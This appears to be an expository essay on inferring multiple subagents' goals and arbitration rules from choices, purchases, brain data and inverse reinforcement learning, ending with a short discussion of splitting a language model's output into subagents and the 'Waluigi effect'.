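A modeler who compares models of the walker by their number of selves and their length is still left with several. Choosing between them takes more evidence or more assumptions. The easiest evidence to collect is more of the walker's choices. Experiments that change only one self take much more work, as do measurements of how she decides. Assumptions about how many selves she has, or about what stays the same from one place to another, take no work to make but may be false.

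### More menus

Suppose a modeler has seen only the walker's choice from the full menu. An auction explains it if the planner has (6, 5, 0) and the comfort-seeker has (0, 7, 5), because the comfort-seeker, who likes the walk best, outbids the planner 7 to 6. If the only options were studying and the phone, the planner would bid 6 and the comfort-seeker 5, so the walker would study, but in fact she picks the phone. Raising the phone's value to the comfort-seeker from 5 to 6.5 fixes the prediction and gives Model B.

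If she uses an auction, the modeler can infer from the full menu alone only that the comfort-seeker values the phone at less than 7, possibly even less than studying. The extra menu narrows that value to between 6 and 7.

More menus help much less in finding out whether she uses an auction at all. If she has two selves, choices between two options can never distinguish an auction from an equal-weight sum. When the selves disagree about a pair, the self with the larger reward gap between the two options gets its preferred option under both rules. Any rewards that fit her pairwise choices under one rule therefore fit them under the other.

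The modeler needs menus of three or more options, and the most useful options to add are ones the person would never choose. With the nap from before on the menu, she still walks in Model A, but in Model B the nap raises the planner's bid above the comfort-seeker's, so she studies. If she does switch from walking to studying when a nap becomes available, neither a sum nor a strict priority order can explain the switch, whatever her selves want.

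If she still walks, the modeler can't conclude that the auction is wrong, because nobody knows in advance what a nap is worth to each self. Model B still predicts the walk if the planner minds a nap no more than it minds the phone. An auction can fit any choices that a single ordering explains if the modeler assumes that one self cares so much that it always wins. Extra menus can therefore refute the sum alone, but not the auction alone.

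### Two selves that bargain

A cap on the number of selves makes some rules easier to refute. For instance, an auction needs at least three selves to produce a cycle in a person's choices from pairs. De Clippel and Eliaz work out how much a modeler gains by combining a cap of two selves with a specific rule.

In this model, each self gives an option one point for every option on the menu that it ranks lower. Each option then has two scores, and the person takes the option whose lower score is highest. Suppose the planner ranks studying first, then the walk, then the phone, and the comfort-seeker has the reverse ranking. Studying scores 2 and 0, the walk 1 and 1, and the phone 0 and 2, so she walks. The Borda count, which adds up the same scores, gave a tie. The person also reaches the same answer if each self names its favorite, then its top two, and so on until the two lists share an option.

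When the selves disagree about a pair, each option's lower score is 0, so the decision maker would accept either. The modeler therefore has to record every option she is *willing* to take from a menu, perhaps by watching her face the same menu many times.

De Clippel and Eliaz designed the model to explain two well-documented patterns. In the *compromise effect*, adding an extreme option makes an intermediate one more attractive. The walker's selves leave her undecided between the walk and the phone, but when she can also study, she walks. In the *attraction effect*, adding an option that is worse than only one of the existing options makes that existing option more attractive. Suppose she is undecided between studying at her desk and the phone, and her flatmate suggests studying in an unheated library. Both selves prefer the desk to the library, but the planner still prefers the library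 to the phone. The desk now scores 2 and 1, the phone 0 and 2, and the library 1 and 0, so she studies at her desk. The Borda count also produces the attraction effect but not the compromise effect, so a modeler can use the compromise effect to tell the two rules apart.

They also prove which choices fit the model when nobody knows the selves' rankings. Call one option *superior* to another if she accepts only that option from the pair, since both selves must then prefer it. Call an option a *compromise* between two others if she would accept either option from every pair among the three, but accepts only this one from all three together. Two bargaining selves can explain her choices if and only if she meets eight conditions:

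- She never accepts an option when a superior one is on the menu.
- If x is superior to y, and y to z, then x is superior to z.
- If she would accept either option from each of the three pairs in a set of three, she accepts exactly one from the whole set.
- She never accepts two options when a compromise between them is available.
- If the modeler adds an option that is inferior to something she already accepts, she then accepts exactly those of her earlier choices that are superior to the new option.
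- If y is a compromise between x and z, and a fourth option becomes her only choice from the four, the fourth option is superior to y.
- If the modeler removes an option that wasn't her only choice, she still accepts at least one of the options she accepted before.
- If she accepts two options, and removing some third option would make her reject one of them, then removing some third option would make her reject the other.

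These conditions are demanding, and the scroller fails the first. She chooses the walk over the phone when those are the only options, so both selves must prefer the walk, yet she takes the phone from the full menu. (Green and Hojman also call her pattern a compromise effect, but they define the term differently.) The walker passes if we assume that she would accept only what she was seen to take. Under this rule, each of her choices from a pair then shows that her selves agree, so both rank the walk first, then the phone, then studying. Model A instead explains the same behavior by a conflict between the selves.

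When the selves disagree, the choices determine the two rankings almost completely, though not which ranking belongs to which self. There is some further ambiguity when the options fall into groups and both selves rank everything in one group above everything in the next. Suppose both of a person's selves rank studying and walking above using the phone and napping, but disagree about the order within each pair. Her choices can't show whether the self that prefers studying to walking also prefers napping to using the phone. De Clippel and Eliaz prove that no other ambiguity remains. The grouping ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of her choices, but it makes it somewhat harder to describe either self as a coherent character.

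Unlike many of the rules in the last section, this one can be refuted with any number of selves. The first two conditions on the list still apply, so the scroller's choices would still refute it. De Clippel and Eliaz warn that giving the selves different weights might let the same choices fit a wide variety of preferences. They defend the limit of two selves by supposing that people can attend to only a few dimensions at a time. That seems reasonable for someone comparing apartments on price and location, but less clearly true of everything a person cares about.

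### The same selves in different places

A modeler can also watch the walker in several places and assume that her selves want the same things in all of them. At home she chooses as usual, preferring the walk to the phone and the phone to studying. In the library she studies whenever she can, and otherwise prefers the walk to the phone.

Suppose she has two selves and adds up their weighted rewards, and only the weights differ between home and the library. The planner is the self with more weight in the library than at home, and the comfort-seeker is the other. As weight shifts from one self to the other, the gap between any two options' totals changes at a constant rate. Studying is behind both other options at home and ahead of both in the library, so it would be even further ahead if the planner had all the weight and even further behind if the comfort-seeker did. The planner must therefore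 like studying best, and the comfort-seeker must like it least. If she had been observed only at home, her choices would have been consistent with any reward for the planner.

The modeler still doesn't know whether the comfort-seeker prefers the phone to the walk. The person as a whole prefers the walk in both places, so the data don't show which way her preference moves as the weights change.

Observing her in a third place can distinguish the weighted sum from a strict priority order. Suppose that at her parents' house she prefers the walk, then studying, then the phone. Two selves with fixed goals and a strict priority order can produce only two orderings, one for each self that might come first, but she has now shown three. The sum can produce up to four. With the rewards in Model A, it produces all three of her orderings if the planner has 40% of the weight at home, 70% at her parents'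 house and 90% in the library. The cap on the number of selves matters here too, because a priority order could fit again with a third self.

All of this assumes her goals are the same everywhere. Suppose instead that the weights are always equal but the value the comfort-seeker puts on studying varies by place, from 0 at home to 2 at her parents' house and 5 in the library. The totals for studying are then 6, 8 and 11, against 10 for the walk and 7 for the phone, and she shows the same three orderings. One could still hold the comfort-seeker's goals constant by treating studying in a quiet library and studying at home as different options, but if every place has its own options, the assumption of constant goals no longer restricts anything.

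### Changing one self and leaving the rest alone

An experiment can separate models that predict the same choices from every existing menu. Suppose the walker has just had a long rest, which halves all of the comfort-seeker's rewards. The table shows what each of the four earlier models then predicts.

| Model | All three options | Study or walk | Walk or phone | Study or phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
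| A (sum) | Walk | Walk | Walk | **Study** |
| B (largest stake) | **Study** | Walk | Walk | **Study** |
| C (planner dominates) | Walk | Walk | Walk | Phone |
| D (majority vote) | Walk | Walk | Walk | Phone |

The choices in bold have changed. In Model A, the totals on the full menu are now 6, 7.5 and 3.5, so she still chooses the walk. In Model B, the comfort-seeker's highest bid has fallen from 7 to 3.5, so the planner wins with 6 and she studies. Nothing changes in Model C, where the comfort-seeker has no influence, or in Model D, where only rankings count. The full menu separates B from the rest, and the choice between studying and the phone separates A from C and D, which the experiment can't distinguish.

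The test assumes that the rest affected only the comfort-seeker, and by roughly the amount stated. The exact amount isn't critical, because Models A and B disagree about the full menu for any reduction between about 15% and 79%. But if the rest also halves the planner's rewards, the bids in Model B are 3 and 3.5, so the comfort-seeker wins and she walks. A modeler who believed that the rest had not affected the planner would then reject Model B even if it were true.

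The predictions in the table apply to these particular models, not to the rules in general. For example, an auction in which the comfort-seeker has (0, 20, 19) also fits the walker's original choices, but in that model she still walks after the rewards are halved.

The modeler can get round this by lowering the comfort-seeker's rewards gradually. If the planner has (6, 5, 0), every auction that fits the walker passes through a stage in which the walk is worth between 1 and 6 to the comfort-seeker. At that stage, the planner wins when the full menu is available, and she studies. When she can only study or walk, the planner bids 1, the comfort-seeker wins and she walks. No sum can produce both choices at any stage, so observing them would refute the sum even if the experiment had affected both selves in some unknown way. If they don't appear, that counts against the auction only if the experiment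 had the effect the modeler assumes.

### Households and shopping baskets

Economists who study households have a similar problem. They can see what a couple buys but not what each partner wants or how much influence each has. *Supplement to "The Micro Economics of Efficient Group Behavior"* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2009) gives an example in which two members maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, and the weights change with the household's income.

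A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose the planner and the comfort-seeker share the walker's spending money. Each would divide its money between goods in fixed proportions, and the share of her budget that goes to a good is the weighted average of what the two selves would spend on it. She buys three things:

| | Textbooks | Games | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month with low income | 20% | 48% | 32% |
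| Month with high income | 30% | 32% | 38% |

Many pairs of selves fit the data from the two months. For example, the planner might want 35% textbooks, 24% games and 41% coffee, while the comfort-seeker wants 15%, 56% and 29%. The planner's weight would then rise from 25% in the first month to 75% in the second. Assuming different weights would imply different goals for the two selves. In the full example, too, Chiappori and Ekeland find a continuum of models that produce the same demand but imply different gains for each member when prices or incomes change.

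Now assume that the planner never wants games and the comfort-seeker never wants textbooks. Spending on textbooks then depends only on the planner, so the planner's weight must have risen by half. Spending on games depends only on the comfort-seeker, so its weight must have fallen by a third. Only a change in the planner's weight from 40% to 60% does both. The planner would therefore spend 50% on textbooks and 50% on coffee, while the comfort-seeker would spend 80% on games and 20% on coffee. Knowing one good that each self never wants is enough to recover both selves' goals and both weights, including how much each self would spend on the good they both want.

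The method fails if the weights never change. The first month's data alone would fit equally well if the planner had half the weight and wanted 40% textbooks and 60% coffee, while the comfort-seeker wanted almost nothing but games. The modeler needs income to change the weights without changing the selves' tastes. In Chiappori and Ekeland's example, a second variable, such as the wife's share of a tax rebate, can also shift the weights without affecting the household's total budget.

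In a household, researchers can sometimes check an exclusion by observing who uses each good. But nobody can check whether a person's planner self enjoys games, so that exclusion has to be assumed. The largest attempt to apply these methods to the selves of one person relies heavily on such assumptions.

*A new year, a new you?* (Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, 2019) uses the grocery purchases of 3,645 people in Britain who lived alone and scanned everything they brought home between 2005 and 2011. People's diets varied a lot over time. The median fall in the share of calories from healthy food between the first and last quarters of the year was about 5 percentage points, as large as the average difference in that share between people of normal weight and obese people.

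Their model gives each person a healthy self, which gets utility only from healthy food, and an unhealthy self, which gets utility only from other food. Both have stable preferences, but their bargaining power can change from month to month. The researchers sorted purchases into 85 goods and ranked them by a nutrition score that the British government uses. They assigned 34 goods to the healthy self and 24 to the unhealthy self in advance. They split the other 27 separately for each person, at the point in the ranking where the model fit best.

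They then tested whether each self's purchases could come from one stable set of preferences. Suppose that in March the healthy self buys a basket with many apples when it could have afforded one with many lentils. If in April it buys the lentils when the apples would have cost less, no stable preference explains both purchases. Almost 20% of the people passed the test exactly, and the others passed when their budgets in the calculation were reduced by about 1% on average. Random purchases rarely did as well. Nearly twice as many people passed as under a model with a single self, and the two-selves model fitted about two-thirds of them better.

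This is good evidence that tastes *within* each kind of food are fairly stable. It is weaker evidence for two selves, because the model allows any split between healthy and unhealthy spending in any month. A jump in chocolate spending in December, for example, could not count against it. The researchers also chose each person's dividing line to suit the two-selves model, while the single-self model had no such setting to adjust.

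Cherchye and colleagues show that, given prices and the total budget, the share of spending that goes to healthy food measures the healthy self's bargaining power. Prices, budgets, advertising and weather explained about 23% of the variation in that share within a person (around one-fifth in the published version, Cherchye and colleagues 2020). The unexplained part was larger for younger people, people with lower incomes, and people who described themselves as impulsive. The researchers interpret it as partly reflecting a lack of self-control.

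That interpretation assumes that the selves' goals stay constant. Suppose healthy food falls from 60% of someone's spending in January to 50% in December. If each self's utility is the logarithm of what it spends, then either the healthy self's weight has fallen from 60% to 50%, or the weights are unchanged and the unhealthy self now wants its food 1.5 times as strongly. No purchase could distinguish these two explanations. The data also can't show whether the selves cooperate. Cherchye and colleagues note that a model of selves acting independently would fit just as well, since neither self cares about the other's food. In an early summary of the work, Cherchye and colleagues (2018) gave this kind of ambiguity as their reason for making no claims about welfare.

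### Measuring how she decides

Two models can predict the same choice in every case and still describe different processes, so a modeler might try to observe the process. Response times are the easiest thing to measure. Suppose people take longer to choose when the winner's lead is small. Model A then predicts that the walker is equally quick on the full menu and on the choice between the walk and the phone, because the best total leads by 3 in both. Model B predicts that the full menu is slower, because the winning bid leads by 1 there and by 4.5 on the pair. However, the full menu might be slower under either model because it has three options to read instead of two. Comparing the three pairs with one another avoids this problem, but both models put them in the same order of difficulty.

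Brain scans offer more detail, and neuroscientists have studied how the brain arbitrates between systems that disagree. The best-known account is *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005). Its *model-based* system works out the consequences of each action from a model of the world. Its *model-free* system stores a value for each action and updates it by trial and error, which takes less computation but adapts slowly when circumstances change. Daw, Niv and Dayan propose that whichever system is less uncertain about its predictions should be in control.

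Later experiments have found brain activity that fits this idea. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* reports that activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, near the side of the front of the brain, tracked how reliable each system's predictions were. It tracked the more reliable system most closely, as one might expect of an arbiter, which replicated an earlier finding by the same team. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* found arbitration signals in an overlapping region when people had to choose between relying on advice and relying on their own experience. The brain may use one arbiter for several kinds of conflict, or the region may track confidence in general while something else uses that information to decide.

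These systems aren't subagents in the sense needed here, though, because they can have the same goal. Both estimate how much reward an action will bring, and they disagree when one of them is out of date. Suppose the walker deletes the only app she enjoys but keeps reaching for her phone. Her model-free system still stores a high value for reaching for it, while her model-based system predicts no reward. A modeler who mistook the stored value for a goal would conclude that part of her still wants the phone, even though every part of her might be glad to stop. Evidence about how the brain settles these disagreements may help show how it settles conflicts between goals, but the rule may not be the same.

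A scan that directly measured the comfort-seeker's reward could in principle tell Model A from Model B, because the comfort-seeker values the phone above the walk in A and below it in B. But it is hard to know that a signal is that reward. Researchers usually look for such signals by searching for brain activity that rises and falls with the quantities in a model. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning*, for example, regressed each key signal of its computational model against the scans. If a modeler did this with the comfort-seeker's reward from Model A, (0, 5, 7), and found a region that matched, the same region would also match the negative of the planner's reward, because the two have a correlation of 0.82 across the three options. The activity could reflect the comfort-seeker's liking for the phone or the planner's dislike of it.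 Adding options chosen to lower this correlation would help.

It is harder to tell whether a signal belongs to a goal or to the rule. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) disrupted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and found that people relied less on the model-based system and more on the model-free one. Disrupting the left side impaired model-based performance only in people with low working memory capacity. The experiment shows that the right side affects the balance of control. But the disruption might have changed the arbitration rule, or it might have made the model-based system's predictions worse, so that an unchanged rule gave them less weight.

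The same question would arise if a similar procedure made the walker study less. Under a weighted sum, her choices couldn't show whether the planner, the part of her that cares about the exam, had come to care less or had lost influence. A scan would help only if the modeler knew whether it measured the planner's reward before or after weighting. The modeler could test this by moving her from the sofa to the library and checking whether the signal changes. If it does, the signal probably already includes the weight, provided that the library changes the planner's weight and not its reward.

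## Estimating goals and rule together from sequences of actions

Most researchers who try to estimate several goals at once have only a long record of what a person or an animal did, without brain scans. They analyze it with inverse reinforcement learning, extended from one reward to several. Unlike a single choice from each menu, such a record shows how often the agent takes each action in the same situation and the order of its actions. This extra information rules out some models, but it doesn't separate the subagents' goals from the arbitration rule.

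### From a record of actions to a fitted model

The modeler starts by choosing a rule, for example a weighted sum of the subagents' Q-values. The next step is to turn the rule into a probability for each action. People don't do the same thing every time, and a model that allowed only one action in each state would fail at the first exception. The usual formula is the *softmax*:

$$\Pr(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)/\tau}}, \qquad Q(x,a) = w_1Q_1(x,a) + \dots + w_nQ_n(x,a)$$

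Here $\tau$ is the amount of noise. When it is close to zero, the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest total, and when it is large, the agent chooses almost at random. In Model A, the walker's totals are 6 for studying, 10 for walking and 7 for the phone. If $\tau$ is 2, she studies 10% of the time, walks 74% and picks up her phone 16%.

A computer then searches for the rewards, weights and noise that make the observed actions most probable. The probability of the observed actions under a model is the model's *likelihood*, and researchers usually report its logarithm divided by the number of actions. If the walker spends 100 free hours in the proportions above, Model A scores −0.75. Random guessing would score −1.10, and perfect prediction would score 0. The modeler then tests the model on actions not used in the search, because a model with many settings can fit chance patterns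 in the data.

Noise in the choices makes the data more informative. If the person always walked, the modeler could infer only that walking has a higher total than the phone. Because the choices are noisy, the modeler can also calculate the gap as $\tau \ln(74/16)$, which is about 3. But this measures the gap only relative to the noise, because doubling both $\tau$ and every reward leaves all the probabilities the same.

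### Different goals with the same likelihood

The probabilities depend only on the totals, so the earlier rescalings and transfers of reward within a sum don't change the likelihood. Many combinations of goals and rule therefore fit the data equally well. Which one the search returns depends on where it started, or on some extra criterion in the program, such as favoring small rewards. More data makes the estimated totals more precise but doesn't help distinguish between combinations that give the same totals.

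The table gives four models of the walker's 100 hours. (Rewards are again in the order study, walk, phone.)

| Model | Average log-likelihood | Selves that prefer studying to the phone |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy self with (6, 10, 7) | −0.75 | None |
| Planner with (6, 5, 0), comfort-seeker with (0, 5, 7) | −0.75 | The planner |
| Planner with (−6, −5, 0), comfort-seeker with (12, 15, 7) | −0.75 | The comfort-seeker |
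| Three selves, each devoted to one option, in charge at random 10%, 74% and 16% of the time | −0.75 | The one devoted to studying |

In the last model, the subagent in control varies at random, and this accounts for all the randomness that the other models attribute to noise in her choices.

The order of her actions can help. Suppose she studies for ten free hours in a row. If she has an independent 10% chance of studying each hour, the probability of this is one in ten billion, so all four models fit badly. A model in which each self stays in charge for days at a time fits much better, but so does a model with one self that wants to study during exam week. Streaks show that something about her lasts from one hour to the next, which could be a change in her goals or in which self decides.

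### Adding up modules

One family of estimators assumes in advance that the arbitration rule is a sum, and estimates a reward for each *module*, a subagent responsible for one part of a task. Constantin Rothkopf and Dana Ballard did this in 2013 for walking, with one module for following a path, another for avoiding obstacles and a third for approaching targets. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (2018) builds on that work and applies the approach to people moving through a virtual environment. Researchers can test such a model by giving the estimated rewards to an artificial agent and comparing its behavior with people's.

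The 2018 paper uses modules because natural environments contain many objects and keep changing. If ten objects can each be in ten positions, there are ten billion possible arrangements, and a single planner would need a value for each. Ten modules that each handle one object need only 100 values in total. This is a good reason to compute with modules, but it isn't evidence that people's minds are modular.

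Modules also restrict the transfers of reward that make sums ambiguous. If the obstacle module's reward can depend only on obstacles, the modeler can't add a reward for targets to it and subtract the same amount from the target module. The same kind of exclusion identified the two selves in the shopping example, where the planner never wanted games. A researcher can measure how much the obstacle module contributes to the total by varying the distance to an obstacle while keeping the targets fixed.

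That contribution is still a weight multiplied by a reward, so someone who keeps bumping into chairs may not mind it much, or may have a module that penalizes collisions heavily but has little weight. The exclusion may also be false, since a person could avoid obstacles because she enjoys open space, which is a separate goal.

### Goals that take turns

A mouse in a maze sometimes heads for water and sometimes for home, and no sum of the two goals with fixed weights explains both trips. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) models the mouse's reward at each moment as a weighted sum of *goal maps*, which assign a number to each location, and lets the weights change smoothly over time.

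The maps are ambiguous in much the same way as the rewards in a fixed sum. Let $W$ be a map for water, $H$ a map for home, and $a$ and $b$ their weights at some moment. Then

$$aW + bH = \frac{a+b}{2}(W + H) + \frac{a-b}{2}(W - H)$$

The mouse could have one goal for water and one for home, or one goal that values both and another that seeks water and avoids home. If the first pair's weights, $a$ and $b$, change smoothly, the second pair's do too, so assuming smoothness doesn't rule out either pair.

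*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) replaced the smooth changes with abrupt ones. At each moment the animal has one goal, and the probability of each next goal depends only on the current one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presented a model called SWIRL, in which the animal's location also affects which goal comes next, and where it has just been affects how rewarding a location is. The goals are *hidden modes*, which correspond to subagents that are in charge for a while.

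The fitting algorithm for this model alternates between two steps. First, it uses its current estimates of the rewards to calculate the probability that each mode was in control at each moment. Then it re-estimates each mode's reward from the moments when that mode was probably in control, updates the probabilities of switching between modes, and repeats both steps.

Ke and colleagues first tried this on a simulated agent whose goals they knew. In a five-by-five grid, the agent alternated between going home and getting water, and the water goal rewarded arriving at the water or leaving it, but not staying there. They fitted a single-reward model and four switching models to 80% of the 200 simulated trajectories. The only model that recovered the rewards accurately was the one that matched the simulated agent, with location affecting switching and the previous location affecting reward. A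 switching model that included only the first effect identified the active goal well but still got the rewards wrong.

Ke and colleagues then fitted the models to recordings of ten thirsty mice that had moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. One end node supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. They divided the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, using 80% for fitting and the rest for testing. A model with three modes fitted best, and they labeled the modes "water", "home" and "explore".

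On a scale from 0 to 1, the explore mode's reward is 0.7 for reaching the water port from elsewhere, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving. Ke and colleagues point out that this makes sense when the port won't give more water for 90 seconds. But the mode still places substantial value on the water port, so a reader can infer rather little about its rewards from the name "explore".

When Ke and colleagues refitted the data with the three simpler switching rules, the predictions got worse and the timing of the goals changed. The simpler models switched rapidly between goals and assigned the water goal to some stretches in which the mouse never visited the port. Models with a longer memory predicted better than the one whose rewards the paper presents, and they barely changed which mode was active when. But the simulation had shown that a model can get the timing right and the rewards wrong.

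Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use the same trajectories but set each goal's weight with a small neural network that keeps a running memory of the trajectory. Their model's average log-likelihood on new data was −0.65, against −0.73 for SWIRL. The typical probability given to the mouse's actual move was therefore about 52% for their model and 48% for SWIRL.

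The reported score may overstate how well the model predicts, because the network's input at each step includes the mouse's current action. If the score uses the resulting weights, the network can assign a goal based on the action it is supposed to predict. With one goal for each action, it could then score close to 0 without predicting anything. Kalai and colleagues' switching models can likewise fit any behavior if the subagent in charge is assigned after each choice.

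The held-out fit also kept improving as Sheng and colleagues added goals. The score was −0.87 with one goal, −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. They settled on three partly because the task has two obvious goals, water and home, and partly to allow a comparison with SWIRL. In a second dataset, of people operating a robot arm by remote control, the score rose from −2.52 with one goal to −0.82 with six. They present four goals for this dataset because the segments became too brief to interpret with five or more. In both cases, the researchers relied on their own sense of what counts as a recognizable goal, because held-out fit didn't determine the number of selves.

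In preliminary experiments, they also tried a version with a different switching rule. It fitted about equally well, but its reward maps were harder to interpret. The trade-off between rule and goals therefore appears in a working estimator, since changing the rule changed the estimated rewards but left the likelihood about the same.

Even behavior without an obvious goal can be explained in rival ways. Ke and colleagues fitted 159 recordings of mice wandering around an empty arena with a model that switches between five rewards. Two of the five had correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 with the level of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, in part of the mice's brains. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses randomly varying rewards to model recordings from the same experiment, and reports a correlation of around 0.3 between average estimated reward and average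 dopamine. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Ke and colleagues' are for individual rewards. The brain data give both accounts some support, but the correlations are too weak to rule either out.

### What theorems say about one reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much an observer can learn about a single reward in the best case. The agent follows a softmax policy and plans for its own future noise, and the observer knows the environment, the discount, the noise and the probability of every action exactly. Their Theorem 1 lets the observer pick any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then produces the observed policy $\pi$ and makes $v(s)$ the value of being in state $s$:

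$$R(s,a) = \tau \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

Behavior doesn't restrict $v$, so the reward has one free number for every state. Sheng and colleagues' version of the labyrinth has 127 states and four actions, so there are 508 rewards to estimate. Behavior fixes 381 numbers and leaves 127 free. Magnac and Thesmar found this ambiguity in econometrics.

The same choices can fit different rewards because an action can be attractive for what it brings now or for what it leads to. Suppose a walker's choices show that going to the café is worth 5 more to her than staying at home. If the trip gives her $x$ and the café gives her $y$ one step later, then $x + \gamma y = 5$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma = 0.9$, she could get 0.5 from the trip and 5 from the café, or 5 from the trip and nothing from the café.

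A second discount rate can separate these. Suppose that on another occasion she counts the next step only half as much as the current one, and going to the café is then worth 3. Then $x + 0.5y = 3$ also holds, so the café must give her 5 and the trip 0.5. Theorem 2 generalizes this. If an observer sees behavior under the same reward with two different discount rates, or in two environments that differ enough, the reward is unique up to an added constant. But the two conditions have to be far enough apart. With discounts of 0.9 and 0.89, an error of 0.1 in one of the totals would change the estimate of $y$ by 10.

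Newer estimators must account for the future in the same way. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes behavior as a changing mixture of recurring patterns and obtains the rewards by subtracting the value of what comes next. The method can calculate that value only when the states are discrete, so the paper checks the rewards in its discrete experiments.

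### What carries over to several subagents

Suppose the walker acts like one of Cao and colleagues' agents, with the weighted sum of her subagents' rewards as her reward. Theorem 2 then applies to the sum but not to the individual rewards, because offsetting changes to the planner's and the comfort-seeker's rewards leave the sum unchanged in every environment and at every discount rate. Watching her in a hundred cities wouldn't separate the two rewards if the weights were the same in all of them. If the weights differed between two cities and the modeler somehow knew them, identifying the sum in each city would be enough to recover both rewards, up to constants.

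For switching models, the theorems would apply to each mode separately if the modeler could see which mode was in charge and each mode planned as if it would stay in charge. With three modes in the labyrinth, one environment would then leave 3 × 127 = 381 free numbers. But the modes are hidden, so a uniqueness theorem would first have to show that behavior determines each mode's policy and the rule for switching. Neither Ke and colleagues nor Sheng and colleagues prove this. Sheng and colleagues do prove that each round of fitting splits into a separate problem for each reward, which makes the answer easier to compute but doesn't show that it is unique.

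Theorem 1 also gives an exact way to turn several selves into one. The state can include the hidden mode as well as the location, so that being at the water port in the water mode and being there in the explore mode are two states. A softmax switching model gives a probability for each action in each combined state. By Theorem 1, some single reward over the combined states produces exactly the same probabilities, even for an agent that foresees its own changes of mode. The labyrinth data could therefore come from three selves that take turns, or from one mouse that wants water when it is thirsty. Most people would prefer the second description for a mouse because of what they know about thirst.

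All of these results assume that the modeler has the right model of how reward produces behavior. If the walker's true discount is 0.5 and the café gives her 5, a total of 5 means the trip gives her 2.5. A modeler who assumes a discount of 0.9 will conclude it gives her only 0.5. Such mistakes are likely in practice. Skalse and Abate note that standard methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, while much behavioral research suggests otherwise. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the models improved.

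Skalse and Abate derive the exact conditions under which such a mistake is harmless, for three standard models that turn one reward into behavior. Their conditions don't cover choosing the wrong arbitration rule for several subagents. Ke and colleagues' simulation is more informative about that case, because estimating with one rule gave the right switching times but the wrong rewards.

### Splitting a neural network's output into subagents

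The same question arises for artificial systems. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a probability distribution over outcomes as an agent that favors whatever it makes likely, with the logarithm of an outcome's probability as its utility. Subagents $P_1$ to $P_n$, with weights $\beta_i$ that add up to 1, combine by *logarithmic pooling*:

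$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of utilities, so this is a softmax of that sum and has the same ambiguity.

Lee and colleagues prove that the ambiguity is very large. By Theorem 11, any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability can be split into any number of subagents from two upward, all different from one another and from the whole. This holds even if the modeler fixes the weights in advance, provided at least two are positive. By Theorem 12, the modeler can also fix some of the subagents and complete the split by adding two or more others.

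To split $P$ between two equally weighted subagents, we can choose any positive $P_1$ and make $P_2$ proportional to $P^2/P_1$. Suppose a system recommends studying, walking or using the phone with probabilities in the ratio 1 : 20 : 1. The table shows three ways to split these probabilities.

| First subagent | Second subagent | Are both better off together? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 : 60 : 1 | 1 : 60 : 9 | Yes |
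| 4 : 40 : 1 | 1 : 40 : 4 | Yes |
| 100 : 20 : 1 | 1 : 2,000 : 100 | No |

In the last split, the first subagent would recommend studying more than 80% of the time if it acted alone. In the other splits, both subagents would nearly always recommend a walk.

The last column uses Lee and colleagues' test of whether a group is stable. A subagent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. In the first split, both subagents strongly favor walking but disagree about the alternatives. Pooling cancels the disagreement and raises the probability of a walk from 86% to 91%, so each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.46 to −0.43. Lee and colleagues prove that some splits can benefit every subagent when there are three or more outcomes, but none can when there are only two. They also prove that no split can benefit every subagent if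 the group averages its members' probabilities, which amounts to choosing a dictator at random.

Requiring every subagent to benefit does not make the split unique. It excludes the last split in the table but keeps the first two. If one split makes every subagent strictly better off, then infinitely many do, because a small enough transfer between two subagents leaves the pool unchanged and both still benefit. Nothing guarantees, either, that the parts of a real network are better off for being in it.

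Lee and colleagues apply their framework to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to have a good property, such as helpfulness, can make it easier to elicit the opposite. They treat the model's output as a sum of components and show that if a helpful component gains weight while the output hardly changes, opposed components must gain weight or similar ones must lose it to compensate. But the same output can be split into components in many ways, so whether there is an opposed component at all depends on the split the modeler chooses. Lee and colleagues accept that the components need not be interpretable or match any circuit in the network. The components are clearer in an ensemble of networks, because its designers know which parts they combined, but they know this from how they built it, not from its output.

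### Checks on an estimate

The most basic check is to simulate an agent with known rewards and see whether the method recovers them. *dynamic irl*, the code for Ashwood and colleagues' method, includes such a test in a five-by-five grid. The test should compare rewards as well as predictions. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that gives up on a goal as its frustration builds. Their model predicted the agent's actions best, but a rival model with only one reward came closer to the true values for pursuing the goal (an error of 2.06 against 2.40). Their model came closer on the values for giving up (5.60 against 6.74).

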